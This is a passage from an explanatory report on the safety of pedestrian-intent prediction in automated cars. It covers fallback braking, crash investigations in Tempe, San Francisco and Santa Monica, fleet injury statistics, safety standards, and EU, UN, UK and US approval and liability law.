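If the total variation distance between familiar and new inputs is 0.2, no monitor that raises false alarms on 1 per cent of familiar inputs can flag more than 21 per cent of new ones. More informative sensors can raise this limit by making the two kinds of input easier to distinguish.

### What the car should do after an alarm

The simplest response to an alarm is to ignore the predictor and return to the more cautious reachable set. The car slows down near the pedestrian and drives normally again once past. This suits an alarm about a single person, and false alarms cause little disruption. If alarms continue, perhaps because fog has moved in, the car should slow down everywhere or leave the road at the next safe place.

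Some automated cars can ask a human to take over, but a driver who has been reading needs several seconds to understand the situation, and a pedestrian at the kerb may step into the road within one second. The car must therefore handle the immediate danger itself. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a car that brakes, stops and switches on its hazard lights if the driver does not respond.

Stopping is not always safe. A car that stops on a level crossing, in a tunnel or just beyond a blind bend creates a new danger, and one that stops across a junction may block an ambulance. Sudden braking can also cause a rear-end collision. Suppose two cars are travelling at 50 km/h, one second apart, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react. If both cars brake at 6 m/s², the driver behind needs a gap of about 21 metres but has only 14. If the front car slows at 2 m/s² instead, the driver behind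 can stop in time by braking at 6 m/s².

The right fallback depends on what triggered it. If someone is already in the road, the car should brake as hard as necessary. If the only problem is an unfamiliar input, gentle braking is usually better, because most such alarms are false and a car following behind could hit one that brakes hard. A checker should test the fallback against traffic behind as well as people ahead, and keep looking for a better place to stop.

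### Pedestrians the detector misses

The most serious weakness of a checking layer is its dependence on perception, which is also largely learned. Reachable sets start from a pedestrian's measured position, so a pedestrian the car fails to detect has no set. Koschi and colleagues leave detection outside the scope of their work. Misclassification can also matter, as it did in the fatal Tempe crash of 2018.

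One reply is that detection is easier to specify than crossing intent. Bensalem and colleagues, writing about learned components in general, say that engineers can state a required error rate fairly directly for detecting objects in images. A tester can usually establish whether a person stood at the kerb, but the same half second of movement can precede crossing or waiting. Detection still has rare failures, such as missing a person in a costume or behind a pushchair, and testers have the same difficulty estimating how often these occur.

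The task becomes simpler still if the checker only has to detect whether anything solid is in the car's path, which lidar can do without identifying the object. This protects people already in the road, but people beside it are harder to protect. To compute their reachable sets, the car must distinguish a pedestrian from a lamppost. If it treated every unidentified upright object as a person who might move at 2 m/s, it would stop for a row of lampposts 1 metre from its path.

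Redundant sensors are the other common safeguard, but they help less when the same conditions cause both to fail. Heavy rain can impair both a camera system and a lidar system, and a parked van can block both views. If each system misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both miss the same person once in a million. If shared causes hide one pedestrian in 10,000 from both, the combined miss rate is about 1.01 in 10,000, roughly a hundred times higher. Developers therefore need to measure how often the sensors fail together, which takes far more data than measuring each one separately.

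## Crash investigations and road records

A crash investigation can reveal how a car's perception, prediction and braking worked together in one real encounter. Fleet records cover far more driving but contain much less detail about each encounter. Automated cars hit pedestrians in Tempe in 2018, San Francisco in 2023 and Santa Monica in 2026, and US authorities investigated all three. Only the Tempe investigation clearly found that the software had failed to predict that someone would cross.

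### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any marked crossing. The car, a modified Volvo with an operator in the driver's seat, approached her at about 72 km/h. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents to find their causes, not to assign legal blame. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash from the car's data.

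Uber's software first classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted a path from the object's past positions and a goal typical of its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, had the goal of continuing along that lane. Objects classified as "other" had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software predicted a new path without using the object's earlier positions.

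Pedestrians away from a marked crossing had no goal either. The software could still predict from their measured movement that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. It never classified this woman as one:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
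| 3.8 to 2.7 | switched between vehicle and other | switched between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, fully in its way |

The pedestrian was walking across the road the whole time. Each time the software changed her class, it erased its record of her sideways movement. When it kept one class long enough to build up a new history, it predicted that she would travel along the lane, because vehicles and bicycles usually do.

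The sensors detected an object more than five seconds before impact, but the software misclassified the pedestrian, and its design turned that mistake into a wrong prediction. The hazard was also foreseeable, since Uber trained its operators to expect people to cross away from marked crossings.

A correct prediction as late as 2.5 seconds before impact could still have prevented the crash. The car was then roughly 48 metres from her and needed about 43 metres to stop, assuming a half-second response and braking at 6 m/s².

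Testing the predictor on hand-labelled video would probably have missed this fault, because annotators normally give a person the same class throughout a clip. The fault appears only when the predictor receives the unstable classes that real perception software produces.

### Braking and supervision in Tempe

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 22 metres away. Uber had programmed it to suppress braking for the next second, to avoid violent reactions to false alarms. After that, it would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision entirely, not to make the impact less severe. The car hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h.

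Uber also limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², although local police calculated that the car could average about 9 m/s² on that road. At 9 m/s², the car would have stopped in about 21 metres, but only if the brakes had acted instantly.

Volvo's own emergency braking was off. Uber and Volvo considered it incompatible with Uber's driving system, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. In Volvo's simulations, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

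The operator was the last safeguard, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before impact. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight of operators among the contributing factors. A count of prediction failures based only on official probable causes would therefore miss this crash.

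Uber later changed each part of the system separately. It changed the predictor to keep an object's history when the object's class changed and to account for people crossing anywhere. It also phased out the delay in braking, allowed hard braking to reduce the force of an impact, and left Volvo's system switched on.

### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then moved off and dragged her about six metres. The engineering firm Exponent analysed the crash for Cruise, and Cruise (2024) released the analysis in a regulatory filing with much of the technical detail blacked out. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combined Exponent's timelines with those in a separate report by Cruise's lawyers.

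The woman had entered a marked crossing against the signal as both cars accelerated from a traffic light. Cruise's learned predictor forecast that she would leave the Cruise car's lane before the car reached her, and she did. During the 2.6 seconds she spent in that lane, the car sped up from about 9 to 22 km/h. She then stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way, and the Nissan hit her.

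Koopman argues that the Cruise car, by accelerating towards her, may have broken a California rule that requires drivers to slow down or otherwise protect a pedestrian in a crossing. He points out that she might have run back in front of the Cruise car if she had noticed the Nissan. The first prediction was correct, but that does not show that relying on it to speed up was safe.

The car later failed to anticipate that she might re-enter its lane. It was tracking both her and the Nissan, and their predicted paths were consistent with a collision. However, the software checked only whether either would obstruct the car, not what might happen if they hit each other. Exponent calls this lack of anticipation a contributing factor.

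It is less clear whether the Cruise car could have avoided her. She landed in its lane about 6.5 metres ahead, 0.78 seconds before impact. Exponent calculated that a braking command at that moment would have barely prevented contact, but the car sent its command about half a second later. A typical human driver would probably have hit her too, because people take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night.

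Exponent also concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted when the Nissan hit her. This is hard to reconcile with its own calculation, because the Nissan hit her 2.1 seconds before the last moment when braking would have prevented the collision.

The dragging had a different cause. Just before impact, the lidar sensors used to locate the collision detected only the woman's raised leg. The software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over instead of staying where it was. A mapping error contributed, because the car was already in the outermost lane but its software did not classify that lane as an acceptable place to stop. A better crossing-intent predictor would not have corrected these perception and mapping errors.

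The US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation two weeks after the crash to assess whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians. Cruise then recalled the software on 950 cars to correct how they behaved after a collision, and later shut down its business. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records that the agency closed the case on 14 January 2025 because of the recall and the shutdown, and contains no finding on the predictor.

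### Santa Monica, January 2026

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives preliminary facts, drawn partly from video. The girl got out of the last of five cars queuing in the opposite lane, then crossed quickly between that car and the large SUV in front of it. The Waymo car, travelling at 27 km/h, braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She had minor injuries.

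When the NTSB released these facts on 3 March 2026, it had not determined a probable cause. The facts do not include when the car first detected the girl, whether it detected her getting out, or what it predicted she would do. The available evidence therefore doesn't show whether the car predicted her movements wrongly, detected her late, or could not have avoided her at the speed it had chosen.

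That speed may matter more than the predictor, because a small difference in speed can decide whether there is a collision. Assuming the girl first became visible 7.5 metres ahead and the car braked at 6 m/s² after half a second, it would still have been moving at about 13 km/h when it reached her if it had been travelling at 27 km/h. At 24 km/h, the limit in the stricter school zone that ended about 12 metres before the crash site, it would have stopped in time.

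According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the agency opened a separate investigation on 28 January into whether a Waymo car that struck a child near a school had used appropriate caution. It was drop-off time, and other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles were nearby. A predictor that cannot see a hidden child could still use those cues to lower the car's speed. According to federal records cited in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, this was the second time a Waymo car had made contact with a child.

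Waymo said its system detected the child and slowed (The Washington Times, 2026). According to The Robot Report, the company also claimed that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 22.5 km/h, but this was hard to verify because Waymo had not released a video.

That comparison depends heavily on the human's assumed reaction time. If the human was also travelling at 27 km/h and braked at 6 m/s², they would have braked for only about 0.2 seconds before an impact at 22.5 km/h. Reacting 0.2 seconds earlier would have cut the impact speed to about 16 km/h, while reacting 0.2 seconds later would have left it at 27 km/h.

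### Injury rates for whole fleets

A fleet's injury rate shows how often its cars hurt people in the places where they drove. Comparing it with human driving requires the distance covered, the number of injuries and a human rate for similar roads. The federal file on Cruise has only some of these figures. Among 1,113 reports that Cruise identified as pedestrian conflicts, NHTSA counted five collisions, three of which caused injuries. The five collisions make up 0.45 per cent of the reported conflicts, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.15 to 1.05 per cent if the conflicts were independent.

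The file does not give the distance driven, so these counts cannot be compared with human drivers' rates per kilometre. The percentage also depends on what Cruise counted as a conflict, so including more harmless encounters would lower it even if safety did not change.

Once the distance driven is known, injury rates can be compared. Suppose human drivers would injure 20 pedestrians over 100 million kilometres on certain streets, and a fleet injures four over the same distance. The fleet's rate is 80 per cent lower, but with only four injuries, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 49 to 95 per cent, even if the human rate is known exactly.

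The injury rate for human drivers is uncertain because many minor injuries never reach police records, and this makes human drivers look safer than they are. If the fleet avoids bad weather or drives mostly on slow streets, comparing it with human drivers on all roads will make the fleet look safer than it is. A convincing comparison has to match places, times and the kinds of injury counted, and outsiders need the company's mileage to check it.

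A low average injury rate is weak evidence of safety in a rare situation. Suppose the same fleet met six children running out between queued cars and injured three of them. Those three would be most of its four injuries, yet its overall injury rate would still be 80 per cent below that of human drivers. If it had injured none of the six, the 95 per cent upper bound on its injury rate in that situation would still be 39 per cent. This figure uses the exact formula because the 3/n rule is too rough for so few encounters.

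Uber's test fleet had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times before the fatal crash there. The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving the company's test cars in autonomous mode, and the car did not hit a pedestrian in any of them. On most of the 50,000 drives, the car probably never encountered anyone crossing away from a marked crossing. If it did on one drive in 1,000, the fleet had only 50 relevant encounters, and the upper bound on the collision rate is about 6 per cent per encounter. Counting every drive would put the upper bound at about one collision in 17,000 drives. Human operators could also have prevented some collisions by taking over.

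### Why injuries don't reveal a predictor's error rate

The injury rate alone doesn't show how often a predictor is wrong, because most wrong predictions hurt nobody. The pedestrian steps back, the car is still far away or an override layer brakes. Suppose one predictor misses one in 100 pedestrians who cross, and one in 1,000 of those misses causes an injury. Another predictor misses only one in 1,000 pedestrians who cross, but one in 100 of its misses causes an injury. In both cases, the car injures one in 100,000 pedestrians who cross.

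Like road tests, injury records are only indirect evidence about later software or a new city. Uber's earlier mileage came before the company changed how its cars predicted paths and braked, and the Santa Monica crash involved only the fifth generation of Waymo's system.

### What companies report

A 2021 NHTSA order requires US companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. NHTSA's *Consent Order*, its 2024 settlement with Cruise, describes the rules as amended in April 2023. A company had to report a specified crash within one day of learning of it and send an updated report on the tenth day. Any important new information was due by the middle of the following month. Each report had to describe in writing what happened before, during and after the crash.

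Cruise's first two reports on the San Francisco crash omitted the fact that its car had dragged the pedestrian. The company had given NHTSA a video that included the period after the collision, but it did not describe the dragging in a report until 3 November, a month after the crash. Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty and amended four reports on other crashes. Researchers who rely on companies' written accounts should therefore check them against video or vehicle data where possible.

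The settlement also required Cruise to send NHTSA more information every 90 days, including:

- the number of cars and distance driven in each postcode area, and whether a safety operator was on board;
- important software updates;
- known traffic violations;
- the measures and thresholds Cruise used to judge safety.

With this information, a regulator could calculate injury rates by area and check whether they changed after an update. But the regulator still couldn't tell how often the predictor was wrong, because even perfect crash reports leave out the many encounters that ended safely.

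To judge a predictor, outsiders would need a random sample of all its encounters with pedestrians, including those in which nothing happened. The log of each encounter should contain the software version, the detection times, the classes assigned, the predicted crossing probabilities, the car's speed and what the pedestrian did. Analysts could then check the predictor's calibration overall and separately for children, for night-time encounters and for each city.

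Recording the car's speed would help analysts identify pedestrians who may have waited only because the car did not slow down. Analysts still could not tell from the speed record what those pedestrians would have done if the car had braked.

Investigations of serious crashes already produce some of this information. The NTSB published the classes and predicted paths from the Tempe crash almost moment by moment, but much of the corresponding detail in Cruise's filing is blacked out. Companies have commercial reasons to keep such logs private, and street video raises privacy concerns. An independent auditor could examine a random sample under confidentiality and publish only the error rates, provided the auditor, not the company, chose the sample.

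## Standards and law that bind the designer

Regulators and courts can hold a designer to safe behaviour without knowing what a crossing-intent predictor will output, because their rules apply to the vehicle and the company. A duty of result requires the car to be free of unreasonable risk, however its software works. A duty of process requires the company to search for unknown hazards, limit where the car drives itself and monitor it afterwards. A duty to compensate makes someone pay when the car injures a person, sometimes even if the company took every reasonable precaution. Technical standards mostly describe the process, approval rules combine process with result, and liability law governs compensation.

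### Hazards without a malfunction

The car industry's main standard for electronic safety, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions such as a broken sensor. A predictor that outputs a low probability for a pedestrian who is about to cross has usually not malfunctioned, because every calculation ran as designed. ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction.

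ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios into four groups:

| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car stops for someone walking across by day | The predictor often misses people who cross while the car is accelerating |
| Unknown | Nobody has considered the scenario, but the car handles it | Nobody has considered the scenario, and the car fails |

Engineers reduce known hazards by improving the design or narrowing the operating domain, for example by disabling self-driving at night. They look for unknown hazards by analysing what could trigger a failure, varying conditions in simulation and driving long distances on real roads, and can then fix or avoid the ones they find.

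Because nobody can count the unknown hazards that remain, a developer following ISO 21448 must argue that the residual risk is acceptable. The developer sets an acceptance criterion, derives a validation target from it, collects evidence and keeps watching for new hazards after release.

The EU's approval rules for driverless vehicles, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), give an indicative figure of one death per ten million hours of driving, which a developer might accept as its limit. By the rule of three, showing directly that a vehicle meets this limit would take 30 million hours of driving without a death.

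A developer can reduce the testing by converting the limit on deaths into a limit on missed crossings. Suppose the car is too close to stop in one of every 100 misses, the pedestrian cannot get clear in half of those cases, and one in five of the resulting collisions is fatal. One miss in 1,000 is then fatal, so the criterion allows one miss per 10,000 hours, and 30,000 hours without a miss would be enough to demonstrate that rate. The saving depends entirely on the three assumed fractions. If the car is too close to stop in one of every ten misses, the criterion allows only one miss per 100,000 hours.

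Even under the looser target, a car that meets ten crossers an hour could miss only one in 100,000, whereas TrajFusionNet+ misses about one in eight clips of crossers in PIE. A developer who used such a network would have to rely on other parts of the car, such as an override layer, to handle most of its mistakes.

### What the newer standards ask about data

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies this approach to AI components in road vehicles. Developers must translate a safety requirement for the vehicle into requirements for the learned component, then into requirements for its data. They specify what the dataset must contain, check it for gaps and errors, and maintain it as conditions change. They must also argue that the evidence from the dataset will remain valid when the component is in use. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document that ISO can publish faster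 than a full standard.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers the whole autonomous product. It requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It contains long lists of topics that developers must either address or justify omitting, including the coverage of training data, but it sets no maximum crash rate and prescribes no particular tests. It also requires an independent assessment and indicators that show during operation whether an assumption in the safety case has failed. For example, if the safety case assumes that the predictor misses at most 1 per cent of crossers, the company should measure how often the predictor misses them on the road.

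According to Ghalan and colleagues, these standards all depend on engineers being able to list the ways a system may fail, but the end-to-end driving networks that perform best are the hardest to analyse in this way. A developer can follow every step and still have a poor list of failures. The standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, though a court may treat them as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

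### An assurance argument for a pedestrian crossing

Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues at Bosch and the University of York published most of such an argument in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (2020), then tested it against real data. Their example is a car approaching a pedestrian crossing on a British road in daylight and variable weather.

The argument starts with a claim about the vehicle, that it will stop if a pedestrian is crossing. This leads to claims about the network that detects pedestrians in camera images:

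- When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the network identifies pedestrians on or near it.
- It misses a pedestrian in no more than one frame in five.
- It places each pedestrian within 50 centimetres of their true position.
- It performs as required in every situation the car may encounter in its operating domain.
- It still works when other components fail in specified ways.

The 50 metres come from the distance needed to brake comfortably from 60 km/h, losing about 20 km/h each second. But at that rate the car stops in 25 metres. The other 25 would allow for 1.5 seconds of reaction time, which is not in the published argument. Reviewers can find discrepancies like this because the reasoning is published.

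Gauerhof and colleagues then derived 14 requirements for the data and checked JAAD against them. These are some of the results:

| Requirement | What JAAD contains | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Crossings of types found in the UK | Crossings in North America and Eastern Europe | no |
| People of types who use UK crossings | Children and a man with a buggy, but no people with disabilities | no |
| Camera similar to the car's | Similar resolution and position | yes |
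| Sufficient range of light and weather | Rain and snow, but no sunset or fog | no |
| Pedestrians up to 50 metres away | Mostly pedestrians very close to the car | no |
| Effects of worn or faulty sensors | None | no |
| Correct labels | Little information on how anyone checked them | unclear |

The network also did badly. Its miss rate, averaged over a range of detection thresholds, was 29 per cent for pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall and 47 per cent for those between 50 and 75 pixels. Gauerhof and colleagues could not check the one-frame-in-five claim because they lacked software to track detections through a video. They concluded that a public dataset such as JAAD was not enough to support the argument.

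The argument's step from data to operating domain allows some input regions to go untested. The network must work in every situation, but the data need only include a "sufficient range" of people and conditions, and the argument does not define "sufficient". If the developers added wheelchair users filmed at noon and walkers filmed at sunset, they could claim to have covered both wheelchair users and sunset, even though the data would still contain no wheelchair user at sunset. Any claim that the network works for that person would assume that it generalises.

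Developers can support that assumption with tests of the combination, a statistical bound for sampled crossings, or a proof over a defined range of inputs. Without any of these, they should exclude the combination from the operating domain or record it as an accepted risk.

The argument also relies on assumptions instead of prediction. Gauerhof and colleagues assume that anyone within a metre of the crossing intends to cross, which they rightly call conservative. They also assume that nobody further away will start to cross before the car arrives. This second assumption can fail, because a car at 60 km/h takes three seconds to cover 50 metres, and someone 3 metres from the crossing can reach it in about two. A developer who replaced these assumptions with a crossing-intent predictor would need to add a branch to the argument, with its own miss rate, data requirements and evidence.

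### Approval in the European Union

A company needs official approval before it can sell a driverless vehicle in the EU. The manufacturer has to show that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk", both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario, so it cannot use a good average to offset repeated failure in one scenario. The European Commission's rules define unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk to occupants and other road users than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable services and situations.

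A car travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h, an ordinary walking pace. If the pedestrian emerges from behind an obstruction, the car must slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. A car travelling at 50 km/h could therefore meet this requirement and still hit the pedestrian at 30 km/h.

The rules also set a time limit for avoiding road users who move into the car's lane, and they mention pedestrians who may start to cross. For most vehicles, the values in the rules follow this formula:

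time to collision = v / (2 × 6) + 0.25 seconds

Here v is the car's speed relative to the other road user, in metres per second. The formula assumes braking at 6 m/s² and allows a quarter of a second for the brakes to take effect. At 50 km/h the limit is 1.41 seconds, or about 20 metres. The car must meet this requirement in all environmental conditions, but only if the other road user was visible at least 0.72 seconds before entering the lane.

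None of these requirements depends on how the car reaches its decision. A manufacturer could meet them with an excellent predictor, a cautious override layer or a lower speed.

The process requirements cover what those tests leave out. The manufacturer sets the operating domain, and the car must detect when conditions such as time of day or light intensity fall outside it and bring itself to a safe stop. The manufacturer must also generate reasonably foreseeable critical scenarios, which should not be limited to values found in recorded data. A company therefore can't defend a gap in its tests merely by saying that its video contained no examples.

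Officials check the manufacturer's safety argument through documents, spot checks and tests. They cannot repeat all the manufacturer's work, and the manufacturer remains responsible for the car's safety over its lifetime, even after approval.

Most approvals so far are for small numbers of vehicles. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) describes a limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type each year and begins to lift it for automated parking. Even if all 1,500 cars drove day and night, they would need more than two years to complete 30 million hours, so approval has to rely largely on evidence other than hours driven.

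The 2026 rules impose a much stricter duty of result for automated parking. The car may travel at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with people who cross or stand in its path. Regulators can demand this because a slow car needs little room to stop.

### The United Nations regulation

The UN's vehicle-standards forum voted for a regulation on automated driving systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The regulation was not yet in force in early December. The Secretary-General notified the member countries on 30 July, and they have six months to object (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than one fifth of them object, it will take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. It will not apply to countries that reject it.

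The regulation relies more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass marks, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). It requires a system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would let manufacturers choose how to apply that comparison if they explain their method. This flexibility suits a technology whose failures are hard to list, but one manufacturer could choose a much easier comparison than another.

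Approval under the regulation will not automatically allow a driverless car onto public roads. Countries will issue their own approvals within the common framework, according to electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

### Careful and competent drivers in Great Britain

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles intended to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard is higher than that of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

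A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", will be responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives. Regulators can fine that company, order it to correct a problem, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The company also commits a crime if it gives false safety information or withholds relevant information. The person in the driving seat has immunity from most offences that arise from how the car drives itself. In 2025, the government said it aimed to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

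The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer to compensate people injured when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer. An injured pedestrian must prove that the car caused the accident, but not that the predictor was defective or that anyone was careless.

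### Recalls in the United States

US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal agency approves the driving software in advance. Federal standards cover features such as brakes and lights, but none specifies how well an automated system must recognise pedestrians or predict what they will do.

NHTSA's main power is to investigate a suspected defect after a problem appears and order a recall if the defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety. It can do this without a rule about crossing prediction, but it needs evidence of a defect, and an untested input region is not a defect in itself. States decide whether driverless cars may operate on their roads.

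The UN has also prepared a parallel document for countries that use self-certification. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the US representative said in January 2026 that the United States intended to publish the draft for public comment. A country that votes for such a document must consider adopting it but does not have to do so.

Meeting a federal standard doesn't protect a manufacturer from a lawsuit. Much of the pressure on US designers therefore comes from state liability law, which juries apply after an injury.

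### A wheelchair user at dusk

An example shows how liability law treats an untested input region. Suppose a company sells a driverless car in the EU in 2027. At dusk, a man in a wheelchair waits at a marked crossing and then moves into the road at 4 km/h. The car detects him, but its predictor outputs a crossing probability of 0.01, so the car keeps going at 40 km/h and hits him. The company had tested the predictor on wheelchair users by day and on people walking at dusk, but never on wheelchair users at dusk.

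The new EU Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers this car because it applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Earlier products remain under the 1985 directive. The new directive explicitly treats software as a product, so a separate company that supplied the predictor could be liable too.

The claimant must prove that the car was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but they don't have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A missing test does not settle whether the car was defective, because whether a car was tested in certain conditions does not determine whether it is safe in them.

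The European Commission's approval rules list wheelchair users among the road users that the car must detect and respond to appropriately, and the general duty to avoid foreseeable collisions covers all road users. The rule about crossing at up to 5 km/h mentions only pedestrians and cyclists, and another part of the text lists wheelchair users separately from pedestrians, so the company could argue that this rule excludes wheelchair users. But many traffic codes treat a wheelchair user at walking pace as a pedestrian.

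The company could also claim that dusk was outside the operating domain. But the car must recognise the limits of its domain, so this claim would raise the question of why it was driving itself at dusk.

A court could reasonably conclude that the company should have found the problem, even if nobody predicted this exact crash. A company can foresee that wheelchair users go out at dusk, and this one had already tested each condition separately. Combinatorial testing would have covered both conditions together, provided the testers had listed wheelchair use separately.

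Under the directive, a company can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, though member states may restrict this defence. What the company itself knew or chose to test doesn't matter. The defence would probably fail here because an ordinary test could have exposed the fault. If the company's own later update caused the defect, the company also can't escape liability by showing that the car was safe when sold.

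**Burden of proof.** The man cannot inspect the network, and even its developers may be unable to explain the low output. If he presents a plausible claim, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose that evidence, or if he shows that the car broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. It must also presume a defect, causation or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and he shows that they are likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

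Disclosure could matter a great deal because the car's mandatory records are limited. Approval rules require the car to record events such as collisions and emergency braking, with the time, place and software version, but do not require it to record crossing probabilities.

Whether the wrong prediction caused the collision may depend on how far ahead of the car the man entered its path. With a half-second response and braking at 6 m/s², a car at 40 km/h stops in about 16 metres. If he entered 25 metres ahead, a correct prediction would have prevented the collision. If he entered 10 metres ahead, the car could have stopped in time only by starting to slow while he was still at the kerb. Crossing-intent predictors are meant to make this early braking possible.

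In many US states, the man would instead have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. He might propose a lower speed near occupied crossings, or an override layer that did not depend on the predictor. In other states, the test is whether the car was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. In Britain, the insurer would pay him first and could then argue with the manufacturer about the design.

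### What courts have decided

The most important recent verdict against a designer involved a driver-assistance system rather than a driverless car. In 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver was reaching for a dropped phone. The Tesla hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides, who was standing beside the parked vehicle, and seriously injuring her companion, Dillon Angulo.

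In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and the driver 67 per cent. The jury assessed the victims' losses at about $129 million. It ordered Tesla to pay $42.6 million of that, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, so the company's next step was to go to the federal appeals court in Atlanta.

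The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for motorways but let drivers use it elsewhere, and that its marketing encouraged them to trust it too much. The jury could hold Tesla partly responsible for where the system operated and what drivers believed about it without identifying the calculation that went wrong. It could do this even though the driver admitted his own mistake, and designers of driverless cars are even less able to blame a driver.

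However, one jury's verdict does not bind other courts, and juries have reached different conclusions. Tesla won two California trials in 2023 over crashes that the plaintiffs blamed on Autopilot.

The crashes in Tempe and San Francisco produced no comparable ruling on the design of pedestrian prediction. Uber settled with relatives of the woman who died in Tempe, and prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against the company. The car's operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. Cruise agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine in 2024 for giving investigators a false report about its San Francisco crash.

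### Should a company pay for failures it could not have found?

Some people argue that a manufacturer should pay for any injury its system causes by failing. Others would make it pay only if reasonable testing would have found the problem. In the wheelchair case the manufacturer would pay under either view, because a few test runs at dusk would have exposed the failure. The two views differ over rare combinations, such as a child on a scooter who crosses in fog behind a turning bus, because no company could test every one.

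The best argument for strict liability is that the manufacturer, not the child, chose to put the car on the road, profits from it and decides how fast it drives. A company that must pay for failures it cannot find also has a reason to make its cars drive more slowly, narrow the operating domain or add a safeguard that works without the predictor. Under a rule based on reasonable testing, it has less reason to take these precautions once its tests meet the accepted standard. Courts applying that rule would also have to decide how much testing of a neural network is reasonable, and the company would hold most of the evidence.

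The best argument for limiting liability is that automated cars often replace human drivers, who also injure people and in many legal systems pay only if they were careless. A company that must pay for every injury its automated cars cause could face higher costs than human drivers even though its cars are safer, and people might have to wait longer for those cars. The threat of damages may also do little to make testing more careful, because a company cannot fix a hazard that no reasonable search would reveal.

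The strength of that objection depends on how much safer the cars are. Suppose human drivers would injure 20 pedestrians over some distance and have to pay for half of them. Under strict liability, a fleet that injures four over the same distance would pay for four cases, compared with the human drivers' ten. A fleet that injures 18 would pay for all 18, despite being 10 per cent safer than the human drivers. Strict liability therefore discourages slightly safer cars far more than much safer ones.

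The EU's Product Liability Directive requires proof of a defect but not of carelessness, and it usually allows a defence if the defect could not have been discovered. Under Britain's insurance rule, an injured child receives compensation whether or not anyone should have found the failure in testing, and the insurer and manufacturer can dispute that question separately.
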